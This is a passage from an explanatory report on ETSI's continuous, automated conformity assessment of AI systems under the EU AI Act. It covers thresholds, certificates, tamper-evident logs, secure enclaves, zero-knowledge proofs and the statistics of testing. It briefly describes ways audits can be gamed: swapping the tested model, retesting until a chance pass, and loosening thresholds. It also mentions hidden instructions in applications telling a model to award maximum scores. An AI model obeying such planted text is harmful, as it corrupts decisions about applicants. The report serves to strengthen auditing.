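| Period of the report | 1 July to 1 August 2025 | 1 to 7 August 2025 |
| Result | 0.3%: pass | 0.27: fail |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |

#### The support assistant passes

Although the assistant's requirement allows no personal data, the threshold is set at one flagged entry in 200 (0.5%). ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that the engineering team documented any rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk.

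False alarms are a good reason not to require a score of zero, but the metric cannot separate them from real leaks. If the tool scans 100,000 entries in July and flags 300, the report shows 0.3% whether the assistant broke its requirement 300 times or every flag was a false alarm and it may have met the requirement perfectly. Reading the flagged entries would show which leaks were real, but the example does not include this step. Even that would not reveal leaks the tool missed, such as an unusual name, so the true number could be higher than 300.

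The tool uses a learned model to find names, so ETSI's rules require the uncertainty assessment to cover the tool as well as the assistant. Neither the measurement record nor the report in the example has a field for uncertainty. The report also omits the number of entries scanned, which readers need to tell whether a measured 0.3% shows a true rate below 0.5%.

#### The demand forecaster fails

The population stability index compares two distributions. In its usual form, an analyst sorts the data into groups and finds each group's share of the training data, *p*, and of the recent data, *q*. The index is the sum over all groups of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*), which is zero when the distributions match. If discounted items made up half of the sales in the training data and make up three quarters now, discounted items contribute about 0.10 and full-price items about 0.17, for a total of 0.27,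 which happens to match the forecaster's score.

ETSI cites a common rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift, and anything higher is major drift. The team in the invented example set its alarm at 0.20. On 7 August the software recorded a nonconformity because the index had exceeded the limit for three days in a row. It also filed a corrective plan, due on 15 August, to retrain the model on recent data and update its input scaling. The next cycles would check whether the plan had worked.

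This example shows the full loop of detection and repair, but the index is a doubtful measure of either. It rises when the inputs change, even if the forecasts are no worse. The provider can measure forecast error directly, since actual sales figures arrive within about a week, but the example has no metric for it. Retraining on recent inputs also lowers the index almost automatically, even if the new model predicts badly, because the index compares recent inputs with the training data.

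The three-day rule appears in the report but not in the test specification, where a single value above 0.20 breaches the threshold. The example also leaves open whether the retailer should keep using the forecasts until 15 August. Both points matter for anyone who wants to automate the procedure. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a similar system for checking results against thresholds, in which each control has a setting that determines whether the software logs a failure, sends a warning or halts the process. ETSI's method changes the status and calls for corrective action, but it has no comparable setting.

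### One report, three modes

The automated steps are the same in all three of ETSI's modes. What differs is who acts on the report.

In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, the provider gives an independent body access to the report and the evidence, optionally through an interface that the body's software can query at any time, and the body reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits a report from either of the other two modes and decides whether to issue, refuse or revoke a certificate. Self-assessment corresponds to the AI Act's procedure for most Annex III systems, including CV screeners, so the method would give their providers better records without necessarily involving an outside body.

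In every mode, the provider defines the scope, leads the translation into metrics, maintains the measuring equipment and oversees the automated runs. The outside body starts with results from the provider's system. Knoblauch and Großmann gave the auditor a larger role. In their example, a company must keep at least 95% of its customer records complete and correctly formatted. The company sends the auditor the raw counts and supporting logs, and the auditor calculates the percentage and compares it with the 95% minimum. The company could still alter the evidence before sending it, but it doesn't calculate the result or decide whether it passes. ETSI's text allows this arrangement but does not require it.

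### The living certificate

A certification body with constant access to the evidence can use software to monitor the certified system continuously. ETSI describes a "living certificate" that such software could update, renew or revoke in response to live data. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity. The certification body is liable for running the certification scheme's assessment and decision rules impartially and correctly.

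A technical specification cannot create legal liability by itself, so a contract or a law would have to adopt this division. The provider would then be responsible if the support assistant's scanner skipped half the logs, and the certifier would be responsible if its software treated 0.27 as a pass. The division does not make either party responsible when the evidence is sound and the software works as written, but the threshold is too loose to protect anyone.

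Existing certification rules are a more immediate obstacle. *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), from the US accreditation body IAS, reproduces the requirements of the international standard for product certifiers. The certifier must assign at least one person to review the evaluation results and at least one to make the certification decision. The same person may do both, but nobody who took part in the evaluation may do either. Whoever makes the decision must consider all the information from the evaluation and the review. These rules also apply when surveillance of a certified product involves a new decision.

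Software that renews certificates without human involvement does not fit this standard. A certifier would struggle to argue that a person made the decision by approving the software's rules in advance, because the decision must be based on all the results, which did not exist at that point.

Accreditation bodies do not appear to be loosening the requirements for automated tools. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), a joint bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, treats existing requirements as applicable to assessors who use AI, even where those requirements do not mention it. Quality Magazine reports that the final draft of the revised ISO/IEC 17024, which covers the certification of people, allows AI in certification work if humans oversee it and the certifier validates the outcomes. The rules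 of a living certificate need not involve AI, but it would be odd to exempt simpler software from the human decision that ISO/IEC 17065 requires.

Instant revocation would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lets a provider keep its certificate by correcting the problem. If the demand forecaster had held a living certificate, software acting on the 7 August report could have revoked it eight days before the repair was due.

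A more modest version looks workable under current rules. Software would monitor the system and update a public status flag, while a person confirmed each renewal or withdrawal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that both of the Act's assessment procedures assume an assessment at a single point in time. It similarly proposes continuous monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment, without requiring full recertification each time.

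### Using a supplier's status as a measurement

The provider of a CV screener usually cannot inspect the hosted model inside it. ETSI therefore treats the model supplier's conformity status as one more measurement. The screener's test specification includes a query to the supplier's assessment system, and the answer becomes part of the screener's result. The supplier can query its own suppliers in the same way, such as the company that hosts its servers. Each company in this "chain of assurance" attests only to its own contribution.

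But a component's status depends on the requirements its maker tested, which may have nothing to do with hiring. Roy and colleagues found that models also differ in the score at which they would shortlist a CV. A supplier could therefore replace one conformant model with another and move candidates across the employer's cut-off, even though the component remained conformant throughout. The provider has to test the assembled system whatever the supplier reports.

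The query may be more useful for detecting model updates. If the supplier's system also returned the exact model version, the provider's software could start a new cycle whenever the version changed, which would help with the silent updates that the planned triggers miss. All this depends on the supplier running compatible assessments and giving customers access to them. TS 104 008 cannot compel a supplier to do so, though a provider could ask for access in the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the Act will require.

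### Who approves the thresholds

A provider that chooses the metric, sets the limit and runs the test could make almost any system pass. ETSI's main safeguard against this is to have "stakeholders" review and approve the test specification before the first cycle. They approve it again after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements, and review the recurring reports. If an outside auditor takes part, it must verify or formally accept the scope and the test specification.

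The protection this gives depends on who approves. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, and ETSI does not say whose approval is required. An independent auditor makes the safeguard substantial. In self-assessment, the provider is its own auditor, and the only other reader might be a cooperative customer or another department. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), an early analysis of the proposed AI Act that ETSI cites, called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks.

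The list of events that require a fresh approval also omits changes to a threshold. After the failure on 7 August, the forecaster's provider could raise the limit from 0.20 to 0.30, and 0.27 would pass. ETSI does require a procedure for updating the metrics, and the auditor contributes to it, so an attentive auditor would probably object. Knoblauch and Großmann had a firmer rule that the auditor must verify the set-up again whenever the scope or the implementation changes. Requiring approval for every change to a threshold would close this gap with little extra work.

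The duty to justify thresholds helps only if somebody can tell a good justification from a bad one. In the support assistant's case, the stated reason for 0.5% is little more than that the engineers found it acceptable. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a stricter method for robustness tests. It sets the required pass rate at the higher of an outside minimum and the rate claimed in the provider's technical documentation minus a declared tolerance. If a provider claimed 92% with a tolerance of 3 points and the outside minimum was 85%, the system would have to reach 89%. Widening the tolerance to 10 points would lower the required rate only to the 85% minimum. An assessor can see where each number came from and dispute it.

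The outside minimum has to come from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, and no harmonised standard yet sets one for CV screening. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards should define families of tests and leave the limits to sector profiles, so that rail transport, for instance, can set its own. A similar profile for hiring would improve the credibility of ETSI's method more than any refinement of the software.

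ETSI is less strict about uncertainty than about thresholds. Providers "shall" identify known sources of uncertainty, which in ETSI's drafting language is an obligation, but they only "should" quantify or document how much results vary. ETSI also gives no rule for a result whose margin of error crosses the threshold. Assessment software needs one because it has to return a status even when a non-deterministic system scores just under the limit on one run and just over it on the next.

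### Requirements that resist measurement

A source of requirements can enter the Conformity Specification only if metrics can be derived from it and it contains elements suitable for continuous auditing. These conditions are sensible for software that relies on numbers, but the law was not written with such software in mind. For example, to assess human oversight under Article 14, a provider can count how often recruiters overrule a CV screener, but a low count might mean either that the screener is good or that the recruiters have stopped paying attention. An auditor could better judge which by watching the recruiters work for an afternoon.

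Knoblauch (2023), one of the method's designers, listed among its limits that some assessment remains manual, that translating requirements into metrics can be subjective, and that some important aspects of quality cannot be measured (*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, conference presentation). Knoblauch and Großmann, also a designer of the method, acknowledged that the earlier cloud version had cut back parts of the quality assessment to allow automation. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) reports that EU-SEC and a later project, MEDINA, showed that continuous certification of cloud services is feasible, but finds that little work has addressed how to derive metrics for certification systematically, even in security.

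Accepted risks can also go unseen. For each system, a provider must name an owner who has the authority to accept risks, and an accepted risk is not part of the assessment. The automated report can then show a pass on every remaining item. To know what "conformant" covers, a reader would also need to see which risks the provider accepted and which legal requirements it left to conventional audits.

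### Legal standing and trials so far

TS 104 008 is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that drafted it and suits documents that are needed quickly. ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008 as a "new standard", which could mislead a provider looking for legal certainty.

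The results of continuous automated assessment can still serve as evidence. The test plans and reports can go into the technical documentation and the quality management system, both of which a notified body examines under Annex VII. This use requires no living certificate or change in the law, and most assessors would probably first encounter the method this way.

ETSI's method is still largely untested on high-risk systems. Neither a support desk nor a stock forecast is clearly a high-risk use under Annex III. ETSI mentions a hiring system free of gender bias as an example of a fairness requirement, but does not specify a metric or a threshold for it. The engine in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* has run on two Annex III systems, but it is a separate design. The closest trial of ETSI's own method is in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, where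 Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) built a proof of concept around a system that answers questions about medical images. They took their requirements from a questionnaire that notified bodies had written for AI in medical devices, and applied only part of it.

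## Traceability and evidence an outside auditor can check

An outside assessor who uses ETSI's method starts from a report that the provider's software produced from the provider's own tests. To rely on it, the assessor has to know exactly which system the provider tested, whether anyone later altered the records, and whether unfavourable results are missing. The records should also be detailed enough for someone else to repeat part of the test.

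### One result, link by link

A provider might test whether a CV screener changes its preference when two CVs swap places. If the provider reports that this happened in 7 of 500 pairs, or 1.4%, against a limit of 2%, the assessor can trace the figure back through a chain of records.

| Link | What the record should contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Its wording, and who approved it | Someone rewords it to fit the result. |
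| Metric | The formula and limit in force that day | Someone raises the limit after a failure. |
| Test set | The version used, with all 500 pairs | Difficult pairs disappear. |
| Model | The exact version | The provider tests a better model than it sells. |
| Configuration | Prompt, settings, tools and decision rule | The provider writes a special prompt for the test. |
| Raw output | All 1,000 answers, including errors and retries | Someone reruns failed cases until they pass. |
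| Verdict | The version of the scoring program, and the time | Unreadable answers count as passes. |

Small scoring choices can change a result considerably. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) report in *Attestable Audits* that a language model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, but 57.4% when they excluded answers their program could not parse.

It also matters whether the test cases were collected before or after training. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) assumes that auditors collect them after training ends and that the model then stays fixed. Under those conditions, the provider cannot have tuned the model to the test. A stored test set that is run every night loses this protection after the first night, unless the people who train the model never see it.

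The assessor doesn't have to recheck every case. If the screener really changed its preference in 17 pairs and the provider recorded only 7, ten verdicts are false. An assessor who checks 150 of the 500 pairs at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false verdict. Couteau and colleagues derive the general rule that, to catch a claim that is wrong by a margin *g*, the assessor has to evaluate a number of cases proportional to 1/*g*, while the provider evaluates a number proportional to 1/*g*². For a margin of two percentage points, 1/*g* is 50 and 1/*g*² is 2,500. The assessor still needs the larger number of fresh cases, but runs and judges only a few of them.

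Honest disagreement weakens such spot checks. Two people may judge the same answer differently, and a non-deterministic screener may give a different answer when it is rerun. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for differing judgements works only if *g*, the size of the misstatement to be detected, is more than twice the average disagreement. If the provider's and auditor's judges disagree on 1.5% of cases, the guarantee covers only misstatements larger than three percentage points.

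### Hashes, logs and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one comma in a prompt gives a completely different hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A provider that publishes hashes of its model, prompt, settings and test set therefore commits itself to them without revealing them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) builds an audit framework on this idea. The framework hashes the model and everything needed to run it as one bundle, and changing a single parameter invalidates all earlier proofs.

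A digital signature identifies who signed a file, and a time stamp from an independent service fixes the date, neither of which a hash alone can do. In an append-only log, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing a result from March breaks the chain from that point on. The provider could still hide the edit by recomputing every later hash. To rule that out, it has to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outsider, such as a notified body or a public log.

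These measures protect existing log entries, but a provider could run the swap test five times and log only the best run. To guard against this, the test software can register every run under a serial number before any results appear, so that an abandoned run leaves a gap in the log. This works only if the provider cannot bypass the software.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into concrete checks and lists tamper-evident logs as one way to verify human oversight. The Act's logging duty does not mention tampering, so logs that the provider's engineers can edit would apparently satisfy its wording.

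Provenance records extend the chain back to the origin of the training data, the people who labelled it and any earlier model the developer started from. They can help an assessor check whether the test CVs were also in the training data. A bill of materials lists a system's parts. Software companies already use these lists for code libraries, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to have faulty labels, a certifier can use the lists to find every certified system that relied on it. The entry for a hosted model may contain little more than the name its supplier gives it.

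Both kinds of record are still the company's own statements, and proving them is hard. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says training is much harder to prove than individual answers because it takes a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing time needed for proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it does so by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results. For now, assessors will mostly have to check provenance through contracts, purchase records and samples of the data.

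### Running the test inside secure hardware

Assessors could be surest about a test if they ran it themselves, but providers guard their models and auditors guard their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A test inside one works as follows:

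1. The processor hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hashes with a key that derives from secrets built into the chip. This signed statement is an attestation.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
3. The provider sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
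4. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result.

The auditor can use the comparison in the second step to identify the running program only if someone the auditor trusts can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise the auditor knows only that some fixed program is running.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Because their enclave could not use a graphics processor, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the enclave with the same kind of processor running without one.

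The model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge benchmark and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though other settings also differed. The design lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The customer then gets a different version from the one tested, which breaks the chain of evidence between the audit and the deployed model.

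Newer graphics processors have built-in encryption, which removes most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a 1–3% loss of speed with well-configured software and a 30–40% loss with unsuitable settings, on models including one with 229 billion parameters. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and assumed that the security holds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attestation takes about 1.2 seconds for a machine with an Nvidia H200 processor.

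In November 2026, Trask and colleagues published the most realistic trial so far. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, controlled the encryption of the prompts and answers, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues report neither scores nor a measured overhead, but cite Nvidia's overhead figure of less than 5%. They expect legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

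AVERI had to trust more than the chipmakers. Google's engineers could not rewrite the model to use only open-source components in the time available, so some of the code remained closed to inspection. Outsiders also could not rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system. A Google service signed and verified the attestation, although the exercise was meant to hide the prompts from Google. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. For certification, a cloud company with no stake in the model would be a better host.

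Hardware enclaves can also be compromised, and Schnabl and colleagues mention several published attacks. They suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a single compromised chip could then leak the model or the test.

### Proving the result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The provider then runs the model on a test input *x*, gets the output *y*, and computes a proof that weights with the published hash turn *x* into *y*. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

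To make the proof possible, software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and uses lookup tables for functions that can't be written that way. The proof therefore applies to a rounded version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to one part in a thousand, which could matter for a candidate right at the cut-off.

The main obstacle is the time needed to compute proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration for many types of model. Scaramuzza and colleagues later timed proofs for small classifiers. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) projected the proof time for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, from measurements on smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR*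 (2025) give proof times for the zkLLM system on versions of Llama-2, a 2023 language model.

| Model | Parameters | Time for one proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-risk classifier | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Image classifier | 3.5 million | 8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Small GPT-style model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | South and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 14 minutes (projected) | Wang |
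| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 13 minutes, plus 16 for cryptographic commitments | *DiFR* |

The hardware and proof systems differ, so the table is only a rough guide. For a language model, one proof generally covers one token. The swap test needs 1,000 answers of perhaps one token each, which would take a single machine about four and a half days at 6.5 minutes per proof. Longer answers are impractical to prove. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments for one 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model. A provider could run the swap test in an enclave every night, but proving it this way would take too long to do nightly.

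Zero-knowledge proofs already look practical for models as small as the credit-risk classifier. The classifier's proof takes about 100,000 times as long as the plain calculation, but that is still less than a second, and checking it takes 0.15 seconds. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the models involved can be this simple.

Several shortcuts reduce the cost, usually by proving or hiding less:

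- Scaramuzza and colleagues tried proving a random sample of answers and recording the rest in a hash chain. With one answer in 1,000 proved, the average cost for a very simple model fell from about 0.6 seconds to 1.5 milliseconds.
- *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes FairZK, which proves group-fairness statistics directly, without a full proof for every person in the data. It has handled models with tens of millions of parameters.
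- The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but its proofs disclose some of the model's weights.
- Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, splits the calculation of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 into small pieces and merges their proofs into one. This keeps the final proof short and quick to check, however large the model is.

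### What intact records leave open

Signatures and proofs would not reveal that a test used unsuitable data. For example, every hash could match even if all 500 pairs in the swap test were CVs of software engineers and the employer was hiring nurses. South and colleagues concede that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Bicakci (2026) likewise warns in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation cannot show that a decision was fair or correct.

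The tested system may also differ from the one in use. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. A provider could similarly prove a good result for one model and serve customers another. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge individual answers afterwards, which would require the provider to prove that the certified model could have produced them. Random challenges deter substitution if the provider cannot predict them, although non-determinism complicates the comparison.

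Hosted models make this harder, because the screener's provider cannot hash weights it does not have. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The model's supplier could solve much of the problem by running the model in an enclave. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each answer comes with an attestation that identifies the model and its audit result, so an unannounced update would show up at once. Bicakci describes a Microsoft cloud service that already lets outsiders verify which versions of a model and its system prompt are approved. The screener's provider would have to find a supplier that offers this, or negotiate for it.

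An accurate log can also miss harm. If a file converter drops the second page of a CV, the log shows a short CV and a low score that looks reasonable. Bicakci's design for grant applications would help because it records one hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text that the model reads. It also reports suspicious content found during cleaning, such as hidden instructions to award the maximum score. But the screener's logs cannot show that a rejected applicant would have done the job well, because nobody hired that person.

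### Personal data and trade secrets

An auditor looking for bias would ideally have every CV, score and explanation, along with the applicants' sex and ethnic origin. But under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies may keep personal data only as long as their stated purpose requires, and people can often demand erasure. Append-only logs make erasure difficult by design, because removing an entry breaks the chain that links the entries.

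As a compromise, the company can put only a hash of each CV in the log and store the CV elsewhere. It can then delete the CV without damaging the log, and an applicant who kept a copy can still show which document the screener received. Hashing alone is weak protection for guessable data such as a date of birth, because anyone can hash every possible date and compare the results with the log. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this.

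Nobody can rerun a case once the CV is deleted, so it makes sense to keep different records for different periods. A provider could keep invented test CVs, version numbers and overall results for as long as the certificate lasts, because they contain little or no personal data. It could delete real applications once the time for challenging a decision has passed, provided it has kept the logs for the Act's minimum of six months.

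Trade secrets raise a similar problem. South and colleagues compare publishing a proof for every answer with publishing a single proof of the total score. Publishing individual answers could help a competitor train a copy of the model, but it also lets later auditors find faults that the original test did not look for, such as lower accuracy for some groups in a face-recognition system that is accurate overall. A single proof protects the provider but doesn't give auditors the answers they would need to find such faults.

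Enclaves allow a better compromise, because an auditor could later run a new analysis program and receive only its result. In Trask and colleagues' design, however, code runs only if both sides approve it, so a provider could refuse an analysis that might embarrass it. If the provider refused, a notified body could use its power under the AI Act to require further tests. Before starting work, an auditor hired under a private contract would have to secure the same right.

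## What statistics says a given amount of testing can prove

Good records can show that a provider ran 500 tests on the system it sells and reported every result, but an assessor still has to work out how much those tests prove. To do that, the assessor has to state conformity as a claim about a failure rate, specifying the conditions of use, the confidence level and when the claim expires. For a CV screener, the claim might be that it mishandles fewer than 0.5% of applications for one employer's engineering jobs, with 95% confidence, until the model changes or six months pass.

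### Why a 0.5% limit takes 598 clean tests

Suppose the screener's true failure rate is *p* and a tester draws *n* cases at random from actual use. Each case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses an acceptable risk of error, α, usually 5%, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = α gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

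*U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

*U* is 0.4997% after 598 clean tests, just inside the limit, and 0.5005% after 597. When α is 5%, *U* is close to 3/*n*, so it is about 1% after 300 clean tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same rule, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). It sets the test distance at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, and allows no such behaviour over that distance.

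The 95% means that a screener at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a screener that passed is below the limit, which also depends on how many poor screeners providers submit.

### Three failures in 1,000

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A screener with a true failure rate of 0.3% would get through 598 tests without a failure only 17% of the time. Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer. If *k* of *n* tests fail, the exact upper bound is the rate *U* at which *k* or fewer failures would have had probability α:

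Σ (*i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) · *U*^*i* · (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = α

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. With no failures, the left side reduces to (1 − *U*)^*n* and gives the earlier formula.

Three failures in 1,000 tests is an observed failure rate of 0.3%, but the upper bound *U* is about 0.77%, so the tests have not shown that the screener meets a 0.5% limit. Software that only compares 0.3% with 0.5%, as in ETSI's support-assistant example, would report a pass. If failures continued at the same rate, the tester would need about 3,700 tests to show that the screener meets the limit, because 11 failures in 3,700 tests give an upper bound of 0.49%.

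| Number of tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 93% | 32% |
| 3,700 | 11 | over 99% | 57% |

A system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing in every row. The tester would need about 6,600 cases to give the 0.3% screener an 80% chance of passing. A provider needs few tests to prove that its system is better than the limit if it is far better, but many tests or some luck if it is only somewhat better.

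All these numbers assume that the test cases are independent and resemble actual use. If the screener always treats a given CV the same way, running 60 CVs ten times each produces 600 results but tests only 60 cases, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 4.9%. If the test team wrote the CVs, the bound applies only to the mix of cases the team thought of.

### Small groups need their own tests

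A system can have a low overall failure rate and still treat a small group very poorly. Suppose 1% of applicants have foreign qualifications. To show that the screener meets the 0.5% limit for them, the tester needs 598 cases from that group with no failures, which would require a proportional sample of about 59,800 cases.

A tester who can identify members of the group in advance can select them deliberately and stop after testing 598. This is usually the sensible solution, but it does not help with groups that nobody thought to define, and real cases may be scarce. An employer with 5,000 applications a year would receive about 50 from this group, so collecting 598 would take twelve years.

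Checking several groups requires even more tests, because each group adds another chance of a false pass. With 20 groups, the simplest way to keep the total risk at 5% is to allow each group a risk of 0.25%. That doubles the requirement to 1,196 clean tests per group.

### When the failure detector makes mistakes

Somebody or something has to decide whether each output is a failure. If an automated detector catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable outputs, the rate it reports is:

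*r* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If a detector never raises a false alarm but misses one failure in five, showing that *p* is below 0.5% requires showing that *r* is below 0.4%, which takes 748 clean tests. The 80% catch rate is also an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the detector caught 40 of 50 known failures, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. The requirement then rises to about 880 tests, and the guaranteed confidence drops to 90%, because either estimate might be wrong.

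The detector can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of good outputs, even a perfect screener has an 83% chance of at least one flag in 598 tests. A person who reads the flagged outputs can correct these false alarms. Finding the missed failures, however, requires reading a sample of everything the detector passed, which is slow when failures are rare.

The kind of failure can also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way. Salako and Muhammad find that assessors who try to allow cautiously for the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a full log may not show whether the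 monitor was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary, so somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

### Weekly checks

If each weekly check in a continuous assessment has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. A provider can also retest a system until it passes by chance. A screener exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a fresh 598-case test, so taking one every week gives it about a 93% chance of passing at least once in the year.

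Constant checking is worse still, because someone who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every case is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly notes that ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. The tester could divide the 5% among all the checks, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) warns that such naive corrections are too conservative because they ignore how far successive checks depend on one another.

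Sequential tests avoid the problem by treating testing as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 0.5% or more. One suitable bet compares a rate of 0.5% with a rate of 0.1%. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is 0.995 × 1.00402 + 0.005 × 0.2 = 1, so the tester breaks even on average. At higher rates the tester loses on average. If the rate is 0.5% or more, the stake therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The tester can look at the results after every case, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, and still have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

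This freedom requires moderately more testing. Without failures, the stake reaches 20 after 747 tests instead of 598, and each failure raises the number of clean tests needed by about 400. A tester who bets that the screener never fails can reach 20 in 598 tests, but the first failure permanently reduces the stake to zero.

An alarm works the same way in reverse. If the tester bets that the failure rate is 1% against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.5%, each failure doubles the stake and each pass shrinks it by about 0.5%. Five failures in the first 90 cases would trigger the alarm.

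Zhou and colleagues extend the method to auditors who decide where to look next based on what they have already found. They tried it on a language-model pipeline that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor learned to focus on the categories with low agreement without seeing the category labels. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the weak spot in advance could confirm it after checking 15 to 25 cases.

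Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. In the simulation, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a planted weakness. Those results were mathematically correct because a pass covers only that auditor's search. A pass shows that the system is robust overall only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that existed. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a valid test has almost no power to declare a pass before the auditor has used up an agreed budget of cases, so continuous testing can justify withdrawing a certificate quickly but not granting one.

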